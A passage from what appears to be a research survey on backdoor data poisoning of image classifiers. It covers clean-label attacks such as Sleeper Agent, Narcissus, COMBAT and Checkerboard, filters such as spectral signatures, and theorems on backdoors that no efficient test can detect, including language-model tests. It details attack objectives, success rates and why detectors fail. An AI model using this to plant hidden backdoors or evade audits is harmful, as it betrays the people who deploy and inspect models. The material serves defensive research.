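where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on the altered ships with their correct labels and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss for classifying patched frogs as ships. The expression is zero when the two gradients point the same way. Finding the best possible poisons directly would mean working out how each pixel affects the whole of the victim's training, which is far too much computation for a deep network.

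The attacker computes these gradients on a surrogate model. A surrogate trained on clean data behaves differently from a victim trained on poisoned data, so Souri and colleagues retrained theirs on the current poisons several times while crafting them. In one comparison, retraining raised attack success from 33.95 to 59.42 percent. They also selected which images to poison, choosing those with large gradients, and *Wicked Oddities* later used selection as well.

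Sleeper Agent succeeded 85.27 percent of the time with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images (10 percent of the target class) and 24.71 percent of the time with 50. On ImageNet, it succeeded 44 percent of the time with 0.05 percent of the images poisoned. These figures are averages over pairs of a source class and a target class, and Souri and colleagues warn that individual results range from almost complete success to very little. Success dropped to about 30 percent on average when the attacker used a single surrogate model whose design differed from the victim's.

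### Physical objects as triggers

The trigger in a trigger-free attack can also be an ordinary object. Dao, Doan and Wong, in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2026), used sunglasses and a fake beard for face recognition, and a tennis ball and a phone for animal recognition. None of the poisoned images shows the trigger object. In one of their attacks, a model trained on slightly altered, correctly labelled koala pictures classifies a cat photographed with a tennis ball as a koala.

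Dao and colleagues describe the task as compressing a set of mislabelled photographs into a few correctly labelled ones that have the same effect on training. They tried matching the two sets' representations, their gradients, and the weights they produce during training. In the experiments, the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network. The attacker knew the network's design, had access to the training data, and altered 26 to 30 photographs, a tenth of the target class.

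Gradient matching gave these success rates, in percent, when victims retrained the whole network. The last two columns are for attacks with false labels, which used either real photographs of the object or a digital picture of it pasted into the image.

| Trigger | Correct labels, gradient matching | False labels, real photographs | False labels, pasted picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 99.1 | 99.5 | 17.3 |
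| Fake beard | 100.0 | 100.0 | 59.5 |
| Tennis ball | 75.3 | 73.0 | 26.6 |
| Phone | 61.5 | 56.4 | 1.2 |

Sunglasses and beards always sit in the same place on a face, while a ball or phone can be anywhere and any size. Dao and colleagues think the pasted picture fails because the network memorises one fixed image of the object and does not recognise the real object. The correct-label attack matches the one with mislabelled photographs, and its small lead on the animals is within or close to the variation across three runs.

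The success rates may be too high for photographs the attacker has never seen, because Dao and colleagues used half of their photographs of the object to make the poisons and then measured success on all of them. They also tested only one pair of classes for each trigger. The attack depended heavily on knowing the design of the victim's network. In a separate test with the tennis ball, poisons made on one network succeeded 81.5 percent of the time against the same design and less than 1 percent of the time against three others. Poisons made on all four designs together did well against three of them, but the attacker still has to include the victim's design.

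### A trigger that resembles the target class

Zeng and colleagues blame the weakness of earlier correct-label attacks on their triggers, which have nothing to do with the target class. A coloured patch is no more typical of ships than of frogs. Narcissus looks for a single faint pattern $\delta$ that makes a surrogate more confident that images of the target class belong to it:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \sum_{x \in D_t} L\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x + \delta),\, t\big)$$

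Here $D_t$ is the attacker's collection of target-class images, $t$ is their label and $f_{\text{sur}}$ is the surrogate. A limit on the size of $\delta$ keeps it faint. The resulting trigger is roughly an exaggerated version of the features that a network uses to recognise the class. The trigger and the content of a poisoned ship image then both support the same label through similar features, so the network is less likely to learn to ignore the trigger.

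The attacker does not need the training images from the other classes. Zeng and colleagues trained the surrogate first on public images of other things and then on the target class. Their example is a face-recognition dataset to which each user contributes photographs. A malicious user has many pictures of one face and may not know who else is in the dataset.

On CIFAR-10, 25 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 97.36 percent. Three images gave 99.89 percent on a set of 12,454 photographs of public figures, and 50 images gave 85.81 percent on Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within half a percentage point of a clean model's.

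However, Zeng and colleagues poisoned the training images for their Narcissus attack with a faint pattern, then tested the model with the pattern three times as strong. They argue that people examine test inputs less closely than training images. That is reasonable for many systems, but magnifying the trigger makes their success rates hard to compare with those of attacks that keep it the same. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, whenever a faint patch succeeded more than 20 percent of the time, a fully visible one raised the rate to essentially 100 percent. When Huynh and colleagues tested Narcissus with 25 poisoned images and no magnification, it succeeded 47.86 percent of the time.

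### COMBAT and its alternating training

Narcissus trains its surrogate before optimising the trigger, so the attacker cannot use the surrogate to predict how a victim model will respond after training on the trigger. COMBAT addresses this by alternately updating a trigger generator and a model, much as LIRA does. LIRA's attacker delivers the trained model, but COMBAT's attacker discards it and delivers a correctly labelled dataset.

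In the surrogate's turn, it trains on a mixture of clean images and target-class images that carry the current trigger, all with correct labels. This imitates what the victim will do later. In the generator's turn, COMBAT adjusts the generator's weights $\phi$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[ L\big(f_\theta(G_\phi(x_i)),\, c\big) + \lambda_1\, S_\phi(x_i) + \lambda_2\, L\big(h(G_\phi(x_i)),\, y_i\big) \Big]$$

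where $G_\phi(x_i)$ is the triggered version of an image and $c$ is the target class. The first term is small when the surrogate assigns triggered images of every class to the target. In the second, $S_\phi$ is the size of the change, so the generator keeps it small. The third is a corrective loss that uses $h$, a separate classifier trained on clean data. It is small when $h$ still gives the triggered image its true label $y_i$.

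So the generator's loss includes triggered frogs, but the only triggered images the surrogate trains on are ships. In LIRA, the model trains on triggered frogs with the label "ship". COMBAT's generator has to find a pattern that a network will learn from ships alone and that will then make it classify frogs as ships, because the victim's training set will contain no triggered frogs.

Huynh and colleagues compared six attacks on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 5 percent of the whole training set, or 2,500 images. Because a correct-label attack can only use images of the target class, this was half of that class's 5,000 images. The second column of figures is for 25 poisoned images, or 0.5 percent of the class. All figures are attack success rates in percent.

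| Attack | 2,500 poisoned images | 25 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 5.49 | 0.79 |
| Sleeper Agent | 60.90 | 9.06 |
| Label-Consistent | 65.69 | 0.79 |
| SIG | 69.35 | 0.27 |
| Narcissus | 89.09 | 47.86 |
| COMBAT | 97.73 | 72.31 |

Clean accuracy with COMBAT's 2,500 images was 94.58 percent, compared with 94.77 percent for a clean model. An attacker who supplies the whole dataset, as Huynh and colleagues assume, can alter half of a class, but someone who contributes a few pictures to a large collection cannot. The second column better shows what that person could do. However, Huynh and colleagues let several attacks, including COMBAT and Narcissus, use a stronger trigger in that test.

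COMBAT also includes a comparison missing from the LIRA and Marksman papers. Huynh and colleagues trained the same generator against a fixed surrogate that had been trained only on clean data, and the attack was clearly less successful, particularly with faint triggers. The two versions differ only in whether the surrogate keeps training, so the comparison is better evidence for joint optimisation than one with an unrelated hand-designed trigger.

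The attack also worked on models with different designs from the network used to make the poisons. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 98.70 and 97.10 percent of the time against two other networks, and 87.10 percent of the time against a transformer, which has a very different design. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it succeeded against the transformer only 23.11 percent of the time. Huynh and colleagues suspect that 13,000 images were too few to train the transformer properly.

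### Why published figures disagree

Several attack success rates in COMBAT's comparison differ greatly from those in other papers. The Label-Consistent attack reaches 65.69 percent in COMBAT, but Souri and colleagues measured an average of 3.66 percent. Souri and colleagues poisoned fewer images and faded the attack's patch to meet the same limit on pixel changes as their own poisons, while Huynh and colleagues left the patch fully visible in COMBAT. Sleeper Agent falls from 85.27 percent in its own paper to 60.90 percent in COMBAT, perhaps partly because Huynh and colleagues changed how its success is counted. The original figure covers only images from one chosen source class.

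The results for the plain patch are harder to explain. Its success rate was 45.01 percent in *Wicked Oddities*, with a tenth of the target class poisoned, but 5.49 percent in COMBAT's comparison, with half the class poisoned. Both used a patch on randomly chosen images of the first CIFAR-10 class. One possible cause of the difference is data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly cropping and flipping images during training. Turner, Tsipras and Madry found that augmentation made a patch in one corner almost useless, while a patch repeated in all four corners became more effective. Small differences in where the patch is placed or how the victim's model is trained could therefore change the result a great deal.

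Yasur and colleagues propose a standard way of reporting these experiments. This would help because claims that one correct-label attack is stronger than another are currently reliable only when the same paper tests both, and researchers usually include their own attack in the comparison.

### Triggers that fool unpoisoned models

An adversarial perturbation can make a clean model choose the target class, so a high attack success rate does not prove that a model has a backdoor. COMBAT's generator trains against a classifier, so it could find such perturbations, and Huynh and colleagues noticed that it tended to. They added the corrective loss to prevent this and tested the triggers on models trained with and without poisoned data. The table gives attack success in percent for three network designs.

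| Trigger and training data | PreActResNet18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrective loss, poisoned data | 94.72 | 93.91 | 93.17 |
| No corrective loss, clean data | 91.29 | 92.54 | 79.81 |
| Corrective loss, poisoned data | 97.73 | 98.70 | 97.10 |
| Corrective loss, clean data | 6.60 | 13.66 | 4.61 |

Without the corrective loss, poisoning half a class raised the trigger's success rate by about three percentage points, from 91.29 percent on a model with no backdoor to 94.72 percent on the first model. With the corrective loss, poisoning accounts for about 91 points of the success rate.

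Evaluators who do not also test the attack on an unpoisoned model may credit the poisoned data with an effect that the attacker could have had without touching the training set. They may also mistake a good defence for a useless one. If a filter removed all 2,500 poisoned images, attack success without the corrective loss would still be around 91 percent, and someone who looked only at that number would conclude that the filter had missed them. The remedy for an adversarial perturbation is to make the model less sensitive to small changes, and inspecting the training data will not help.

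The question is especially relevant to Narcissus, whose trigger comes from a surrogate trained without poisoned data. Huynh and colleagues call the approach quite similar to an adversarial attack. Zeng and colleagues list an attack success rate of 0.44 percent for a clean CIFAR-10 model. A model with 95.59 percent accuracy would put ordinary images in a given wrong class about that often, so the figure may come from images without the trigger. If so, it doesn't measure how the magnified pattern affects an unpoisoned model.

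### A pattern derived by hand

Narcissus and COMBAT both need a surrogate and a good deal of computation. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, asked whether a trigger could work as well without any learning by the attacker. They started from the idea that a network will pick up a fixed pattern more easily if the pattern stands out from the ways in which natural images vary. For a pattern $\delta$ added to every image, they measured this by

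$$\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of natural images, a table of how the values of each pair of pixels vary together. The expression is large when $\delta$ changes an image in a way that natural images seldom differ from one another.

Yang and colleagues assumed only that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike and that the trigger changes brightness but not colour. They did not estimate $\Sigma$ from data. Under their assumptions, the pattern that stands out most is a fine checkerboard, in which each pixel differs as much as possible from its neighbours. They proved that no other pattern does as well by this measure, except the same checkerboard with light and dark swapped.

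On CIFAR-10, with 20 poisoned images, or 0.4 percent of the target class, Checkerboard succeeded 95.72 percent of the time. With the same number of images and the same limit on how much they could be changed, COMBAT succeeded 6.08 percent of the time and Narcissus 0.53 percent. With only one poisoned image, Checkerboard still succeeded 74.41 percent of the time. As a control, Yang and colleagues also tested the checkerboard on unpoisoned models, where it succeeded at most 5.20 percent of the time, so nearly all of its success comes from the poisoned data.

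In the same experiments, the Narcissus pattern had almost no effect after 20 poisoned images (0.53 percent), so at that strength it was not acting as an adversarial perturbation either. How it behaves at three times that strength is still unknown.

The reported gap between Checkerboard and COMBAT probably overstates the real difference. Huynh and colleagues reported 72.31 percent for COMBAT with 25 poisoned images, and five extra images can hardly explain the difference from 6.08 percent. They allowed a stronger trigger, and Yang and colleagues may also have tuned the rival method less carefully than their own. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a harder set, Checkerboard's lead was smaller, at 83.76 percent against 57.68. It also needed many more images there, 520, which is only 0.4 percent of the whole set but 40 percent of the target class. Against two transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10,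 20 images gave between 36 and 50 percent.

Even with a generous allowance for tuning, a pattern designed without a surrogate model or any images can plant a backdoor with very few correctly labelled poisons. High attack success is therefore weak evidence that a trigger had to be learned. Unlike a fixed pattern, a generator like COMBAT's can still compute a different trigger for each image, so a defender who recovers one trigger does not have the rest.

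The mathematics behind Checkerboard concerns pixels and does not prove that a network will learn the pattern. Yang and colleagues test that experimentally. Because the pattern is chosen to stand out as much as possible from natural images, a defender should, at least in principle, be able to detect it with a program that models how natural images vary.

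## Theory: what an outlier filter can and cannot detect

A program that searches a training set for poisoned images needs a measure of how unusual each image is. Pixel values usually give a poor measure, because photographs of ships differ from one another far more than a small patch changes any of them. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, compared the network's representations of the images instead. Training tends to amplify the network's response to a trigger, so two images that differ only by a one-pixel trigger can have very different representations.

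### How spectral signatures work

The method suits a victim who has the training data and trains the model. The defender first trains a network on the whole suspect dataset, including any poisons. The program then takes all the images with one label, such as "ship", and computes the representation $R(x_i)$ of each. It subtracts the class average $\hat{R}$, which leaves each image's displacement from a typical ship. Next it finds the direction $v$ in which these displacements vary most, and it scores each image by its squared distance from the average in that direction:

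$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The program removes the images with the highest scores and does the same for every other label. The defender then trains a network from scratch on the remaining images.

Suppose a few hundred frogs labelled "ship" lie off to one side of the real ships. They stretch the class in that direction, so the direction of greatest variance points roughly towards them, and the frogs get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues saw this when they added cars labelled "cat" to the cats of CIFAR-10. The largest singular value, which measures the spread along $v$, rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. Two simpler measures, the length of each representation and its position along a random direction, worked less well because clean and poisoned images overlapped.

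In the main experiments, the trigger was a single pixel or a small shape, and the poisons had false labels. With 500 poisons added to a class of 5,000, the backdoored networks assigned 90 to 100 percent of triggered images to the target class. The filter missed at most seven of the 500. After retraining, attack success was within one percentage point of the rate for a clean network. With 250 poisons, the filter missed 57 in the worst case, but retraining still cut attack success from 74.2 to 2.0 percent.

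The defender has to supply an upper bound on the number of poisons, and the filter removes one and a half times that many images from each class. With a bound of 500 on CIFAR-10, it removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 7,000 of those 7,500 images are clean. This loss is tolerable when data is plentiful. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the method to models that work with program code.

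### How far apart the poisons must be

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method works. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ the average representations of its clean and poisoned images, and $\sigma^2$ an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

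If it holds, less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean images score above some cut-off, and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisons score below the same cut-off.

The constant 6 applies to idealised, unlimited data, and Tran and colleagues call it somewhat arbitrary. Their version for a finite sample has 10 in its place and also requires enough images. For a class of 5,000, the condition gives these distances between the two averages, in units of $\sigma$:

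| Poisons | Share of the class | Distance with constant 6 | Distance with constant 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 percent | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 250 | 5 percent | 11.0 | 14.1 |
| 50 | 1 percent | 24.5 | 31.6 |
| 25 | 0.5 percent | 34.6 | 44.7 |

The distance grows as the share shrinks because a small group has little effect on the variance of the class. Poisons at distance $\|\Delta\|$ add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ to the variance along the line between the two averages. At a distance of 7.7 standard deviations, 500 poisons add about $5.4\sigma^2$, which exceeds any ordinary variation in the class, but 25 poisons add only $0.3\sigma^2$. With so few poisons, the direction of greatest variance may reflect something harmless, such as the difference between ships at sea and ships in harbour, in which case the program will remove the wrong images. Narcissus and COMBAT both had some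 success with 25 poisons in a class of this size.

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so when it fails, the filter may or may not work. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given variance and so allows for many more extreme values than most real data contains. A filter may therefore find 25 poisons that are much closer than 35 standard deviations.

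Variation within the clean class also matters, since a larger $\sigma$ requires a larger distance. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging CIFAR-10's cats and dogs into one "pets" class and adding car images that contained the trigger and were labeled "pets". The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. Apparently, mixing two kinds of animal added little variation compared with the cars' distance from the class.

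### Why correct labels can reduce the distance

A frog labelled "ship" still has the shape and colours of a frog, and the network also responds to its trigger. Both differences push the average of the poisons away from the average of the real ships. Tran and colleagues attribute the strong signal in the representations to the changed label. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) similarly suggests that the network must respond to the trigger strongly enough to outweigh the frog's other features, though it found that such separation is common but not inevitable.

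A correctly labelled poison is a real ship with a small alteration, so it differs from the other ships only in that alteration and in the network's learned response to it. If that response is weak, the distance between the average of the poisons and the average of the clean ships can be small, even when poisons make up a large share of the class.

Saha and colleagues tested spectral signatures on their hidden-trigger attack, in which the poisoned images have correct labels and do not contain the trigger patch. They gave the filter the class that contained the poisons, which a real defender would not know. The filter flagged 135 images, enough to include all 100 poisons, but for most pairs of classes it caught none of them, and in the best case it caught almost half.

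The poisons were about 11 percent of the class, as large a share as in Tran and colleagues' successful tests. Saha and colleagues attribute the filter's failure to the small distance between clean and poisoned representations. Picking 135 images at random would have found about 15 poisons, but the filter found none. This suggests that most of the poisons were closer to the average than many clean images were, along the direction the filter used.

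However, poisons with correct labels may still lie far from the rest of their class. In the label-consistent attack of Turner, Tsipras and Madry, the network learned to rely on the patch. A strong response to the patch could separate the poisons from the clean examples in their class.

### When a trigger looks like an ordinary feature

The separation condition assumes that poisons are the outliers. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nothing in the data itself justifies this assumption. Statisticians who study corrupted data usually assume that the clean data follow a mathematical form, such as a bell curve, and look for points that do not fit, but nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs.

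To illustrate the problem, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on the altered set were more likely to predict "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture of something else. But an honest photographer could also have collected many pictures of cats in hats. If the two datasets contained the same images, no program could identify which one was poisoned, because they would differ only in how they were made.

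They also point out that some datasets contain triggers without any tampering. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that antlers have a similar effect for "deer" on CIFAR-10. The tennis ball is a weaker example than the hats, since that label is arguably correct for a picture containing a tennis ball. In both cases, though, the model has learned a real regularity in its training data, just as it does with a planted trigger.

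Every filter therefore needs an assumption about the clean data or the attack. The spectral signatures defence assumes that the representations of clean and poisoned examples are separated. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisons does not improve accuracy on clean images. Khaddaj and colleagues note that clean-label attacks can violate the last assumption. An altered image of a ship with the correct label can still help a network learn what ships look like.

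The hats are only an illustration, but *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a related theorem. The detector in the theorem has the whole training set and the exact probability distribution of clean data, which is more than any real auditor has, but it doesn't know how the attacker's examples are distributed. If infinitely many different examples are possible, every such detector does no better than random guessing on some combination of clean data and attack.

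When the number of possible examples is finite, reliably detecting every attack requires a training set whose size grows roughly with the square root of that number. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take $256^{3072}$ different values. The square root of that is a number with about 3,700 digits, far larger than any dataset will ever be.

An important exception to the theorem is that a detector that knows the clean distribution exactly can succeed if clean and poisoned examples never overlap. For example, such a detector could easily find a yellow square that never occurs in clean photographs. Pichler and colleagues also stress that detection can work in specific cases. Their theorem rules out a single detector for all possible attacks, but a detector designed for a plausible range of attacks may still do well.

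### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature here is any property that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be a model's average output on images with feature $\phi$ after training on exactly $k$ other images that have it, where a higher output means more confidence in the labelled class. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such image:

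$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because adding one photograph of it to the training set can noticeably improve a model's answers about that breed, whereas adding one more photograph with some sky in it changes very little.

The assumption is reasonable. A model trained without poisons should not respond to the trigger, and a model trained with all of them should respond strongly, so the response has to rise steeply at some point as poisons are added. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have little reason to remove only the planted one.

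However, the assumption does not directly cover trigger-free attacks such as Sleeper Agent, because no training image has the feature in question. A detector would have to rely on some other property that the altered images share.

To measure strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment, most of them on random halves of CIFAR-10. This took about a day per experiment on 16 graphics processors. They compared the networks to estimate how each training image affects a model's output on every other image. Poisoned images with the same trigger make a model more confident about one another's labels. The detector therefore looks for groups of images that strongly support one another, scores each image by how often it appears in such groups, and removes the highest-scoring images.

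Khaddaj and colleagues proved that an exact search finds all the poisoned images and no others if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature and the estimates are accurate enough. An exact search takes too long, so their program uses an approximate one, which the proof does not cover.

Their main results table gives the model's accuracy when the trigger is added to every test image, so a low figure means a strong attack. On CIFAR-10, an attack that always succeeds still leaves about 10 percent accuracy, because images from the target class are labelled correctly. The first column of results below gives this accuracy without a defence. The other columns give attack success, where a high figure means a strong attack. All figures are in percent.

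| Labels and poisoning rate | Accuracy on triggered images, no defence | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after spectral signatures | Attack success after Khaddaj and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, 1.5 | 19.90 | 87.94 | 73.78 | 0.81 |
| False, 5 | 12.92 | 96.38 | 95.40 | 1.44 |
| False, 1.5 | 49.57 | 50.49 | 10.44 | 1.18 |
| False, 5 | 10.67 | 99.21 | 95.85 | 2.30 |
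| Correct, adversarial, 1.5 | 75.58 | 15.66 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Correct, adversarial, 5 | 41.89 | 58.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Correct, plain patch, 5 | 71.68 | 26.09 | 9.17 | 3.56 |
| Correct, plain patch, 10 | 52.08 | 50.62 | 24.72 | 3.42 |

The new detector reduced attack success to less than 4 percent in every run and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An existing filter that examines a model's behavior rather than its representations kept attack success below 1 percent in the first six runs and did worse than the new detector only in the last two.

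In the second run, there were so many poisons that even half of the training set contained enough to establish the backdoor fully. Adding one more therefore made no difference, and the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on random subsets of 30 percent. They diagnosed the problem by checking the results against the known poisons, which a real defender could not do.

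Spectral signatures worked better against correctly labeled poisons than against most of the falsely labeled ones, the opposite of what the simple argument about distance suggests. There are two likely reasons. The adversarial versions are the label-consistent attack, which makes the network respond strongly to the patch. False labels also make an attack more efficient, so it can succeed even when the filter misses only a few poisons. Attack success after filtering therefore depends on both how many poisons the filter misses and how many the attack needs.

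These results are good evidence that a filter can find correctly labelled poisons when the network relies on their patch, but they cover only patch triggers, not learned triggers such as COMBAT's. The correct-label attacks were also fairly weak to begin with, at 59 percent success or less. It is unclear whether the poisoning rates in the table refer to the whole training set or to the target class.

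### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Pichler and colleagues proved that every detector fails against some attack, but another detector might catch that attack. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a stronger result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* for attackers who supply a finished model. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, a single method of planting a backdoor defeats every efficient detector, meaning every detector whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The backdoor is undetectable in the sense that no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one appreciably better than by guessing.

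When Goldwasser and colleagues give the detector access to the weights, the networks are very simple. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) extended one of these cases to pretrained image classifiers with many layers. The results differ in what the observer can see and in their assumptions.

| Source | What the observer has | Models covered | Problem assumed to be hard |
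|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | The model's answers to chosen inputs | Any classifier | Forging a digital signature |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | All weights and the training data | Random Fourier features | Continuous Learning With Errors |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | All weights and the training data | Random networks with one hidden layer | Sparse PCA |
| Choudhary and colleagues | All weights and knowledge of the data distribution | Pretrained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Sparse PCA |

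In the first case, the observer cannot feasibly find an input on which the original and backdoored models give different answers, so testing accuracy on more images will not help. The guarantee does not cover someone who can read the weights.

In the second and third cases, the observer can read everything, but the models are far simpler than the classifiers in most backdoor experiments. The random Fourier features method passes the input through a layer of random numbers and trains only what comes after it. The attacker follows the customer's training procedure on the customer's own data and interferes only with the random numbers, so a data audit would find nothing wrong, as with LIRA.

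The spectral signatures filter looks for the direction in which data varies most. In a closely related problem, Sparse PCA, the data is either pure noise or noise with slightly more variance in one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates, and the task is to tell which. Researchers believe that no efficient program can do this when the extra variance is small enough. Much of the evidence comes from the planted clique problem, where the task is to tell whether someone has hidden a fully connected group in a random network of $n$ points. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of work have produced no efficient method for groups much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$.

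These conjectures are well supported but unproven, and researchers sometimes break cryptography. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's post-quantum standards. A weakness in one signature scheme would not overturn Goldwasser and colleagues' first result, which requires only that some signature scheme remain secure.

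Choudhary and colleagues' theorem comes closest to covering the models people use, but it has several limits. It compares the backdoored model with a copy of a clean model that has had noise added to its weights, rather than with normally trained models. They argue that a sound detector must accept the noisy copy because the copy has no backdoor and gives almost the same answers as the original. But if honest suppliers rarely add such noise, a cautious customer might still reject any model that has it, and the theorem does not rule that out.

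The guarantee is also asymptotic. A detector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but the theorem gives no figure for a layer of a particular size. In the experiments, the backdoor lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 97.5 to 97.3 percent for a vision transformer, and from 86.8 to 78.3 percent for a more traditional network. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect would probably notice the second drop.

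Defenders may be able to prevent or remove a backdoor even if they cannot detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could require proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure with properly random numbers. They also analyse adding noise to each input before classifying it, which can neutralise a trigger if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input.

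None of these theorems shows that poisoned training data can create an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues thought this was probably impossible, because of the success of spectral methods. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a narrower result for poisons with false labels. If training can learn the attacker's trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many representative examples can learn it by running the same training. In tests on four language models with a secret but learnable rule, the backdoored models followed the rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, neither the backdoored models nor the defender's models did better than chance.

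The theorem applies to working out the trigger rule when the defender already has examples of triggered inputs, not to discovering that a backdoor exists. Kaneko also assumes that information about the trigger reaches the model only through the labels. The theorem therefore does not cover correctly labelled poisons, because the attacker puts that information into the images.

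## Tests of automatic filters on poisoned training sets

Nobody can define clean photographs exactly, so each filter measures something easier, usually how a network trained on the suspect data responds to each image. The choice of measurement determines which poisons a filter can find. Most of the published tests use CIFAR-10, and all of them concern the data route, where the defender has the whole training set.

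### What the filters look for

Like spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE and FLARE rely on the assumption that the poisons form a group in the network's representations. Activation clustering splits the last-layer activations of each class into two clusters and flags the smaller one. SPECTRE estimates the average and covariance of each class using methods that a minority of poisons cannot distort much. It then rescales the representations so that ordinary variation is about equal in every direction, which makes a small group of poisons more likely to stand out. FLARE, as Han and colleagues describe it, combines unusual activations from all the hidden layers, because poisons may separate from clean images at different depths. It then splits the dataset into two clusters and flags the more stable one.

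These three filters can detect poisons even when the labels are correct, but only if the network responds to the poisons in a common way, and an attacker has some control over that. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* that attacks designed against representation-based filters have defeated them.

Deep k-NN flags an image if its label differs from the most common label among the images whose representations are nearest to it. This can catch some correctly labelled poisons as well as false labels. In an attack that matches representations, a person sees a ship labelled "ship", but the network places the image among the frogs, so the filter can flag it because most of its neighbours are labelled "frog". If the trigger exaggerates the features of ships, as in Narcissus, the neighbours should be ships too, and the filter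 would have nothing to flag.

Qi and colleagues' own filter, Confusion Training, deliberately spoils the network's ability to recognise ordinary objects. The defender needs a small clean reference set, 2,000 images by default, and trains a network on the suspect data and the reference images together. In each step, the training program gives the reference images new, random wrong labels. The loss is

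$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, \tilde{y}\big) + (\lambda - 1)\, L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y^*\big)\Big]$$

where $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{y}$ are a suspect image and its label, $x'$ is a reference image, $y^*$ is its wrong label and $\lambda$ is large enough that the wrong labels dominate. Because the wrong labels keep changing, the network cannot memorise them. It loses the connection between hulls and the label "ship", but no reference image carries the trigger, so the connection between the trigger and "ship" survives. The program then flags the images whose labels the network still predicts correctly. All this assumes that a network can learn the trigger without the ordinary features of the class, which is doubtful for a trigger made out of those features.

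Meta-Sift, from Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, approaches the problem from the other end. It looks for a small set of images that are almost certainly clean, which other defences can then use as their reference set. It assumes that a network trained only on clean images will predict the labels of poisons badly. The ideal procedure would therefore look for the part $B$ of the dataset that makes a network trained on it do worst on everything else:

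$$\max_{B} \sum_{i \notin B} L\big(f_{\theta^*(B)}(x_i),\, y_i\big), \qquad \theta^*(B) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i \in B} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Trying every possible $B$ is infeasible, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights during a short training run, averages them over several such runs and keeps the images with the highest weights.

Meta-Sift's assumption holds fully for a frog labelled "ship" but much less well for a slightly altered ship with the same label. In the tests on German traffic signs, Meta-Sift separated BadNets poisons from clean images almost completely. With Narcissus poisons, its selection of clean images stayed nearly free of poisons only up to about 2,000 images, or 5 percent of the dataset. The two attacks had different poisoning rates, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

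### Four backdoors with correct labels

Most defences with a reference set assume that it contains only clean images. Han and colleagues argue that anyone who inspects images closely enough to certify them as clean will sometimes find a poisoned one, and that it is too informative to throw away. Their filter, SAGE, starts from 22 verified images from CIFAR-10, with two clean images from each class and two poisoned ones.

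Twenty-two images are far too few to train a classifier on, so SAGE fits nothing to them. It uses a network trained beforehand on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, to place similar images close together. Each suspect image $i$ then gets the score

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

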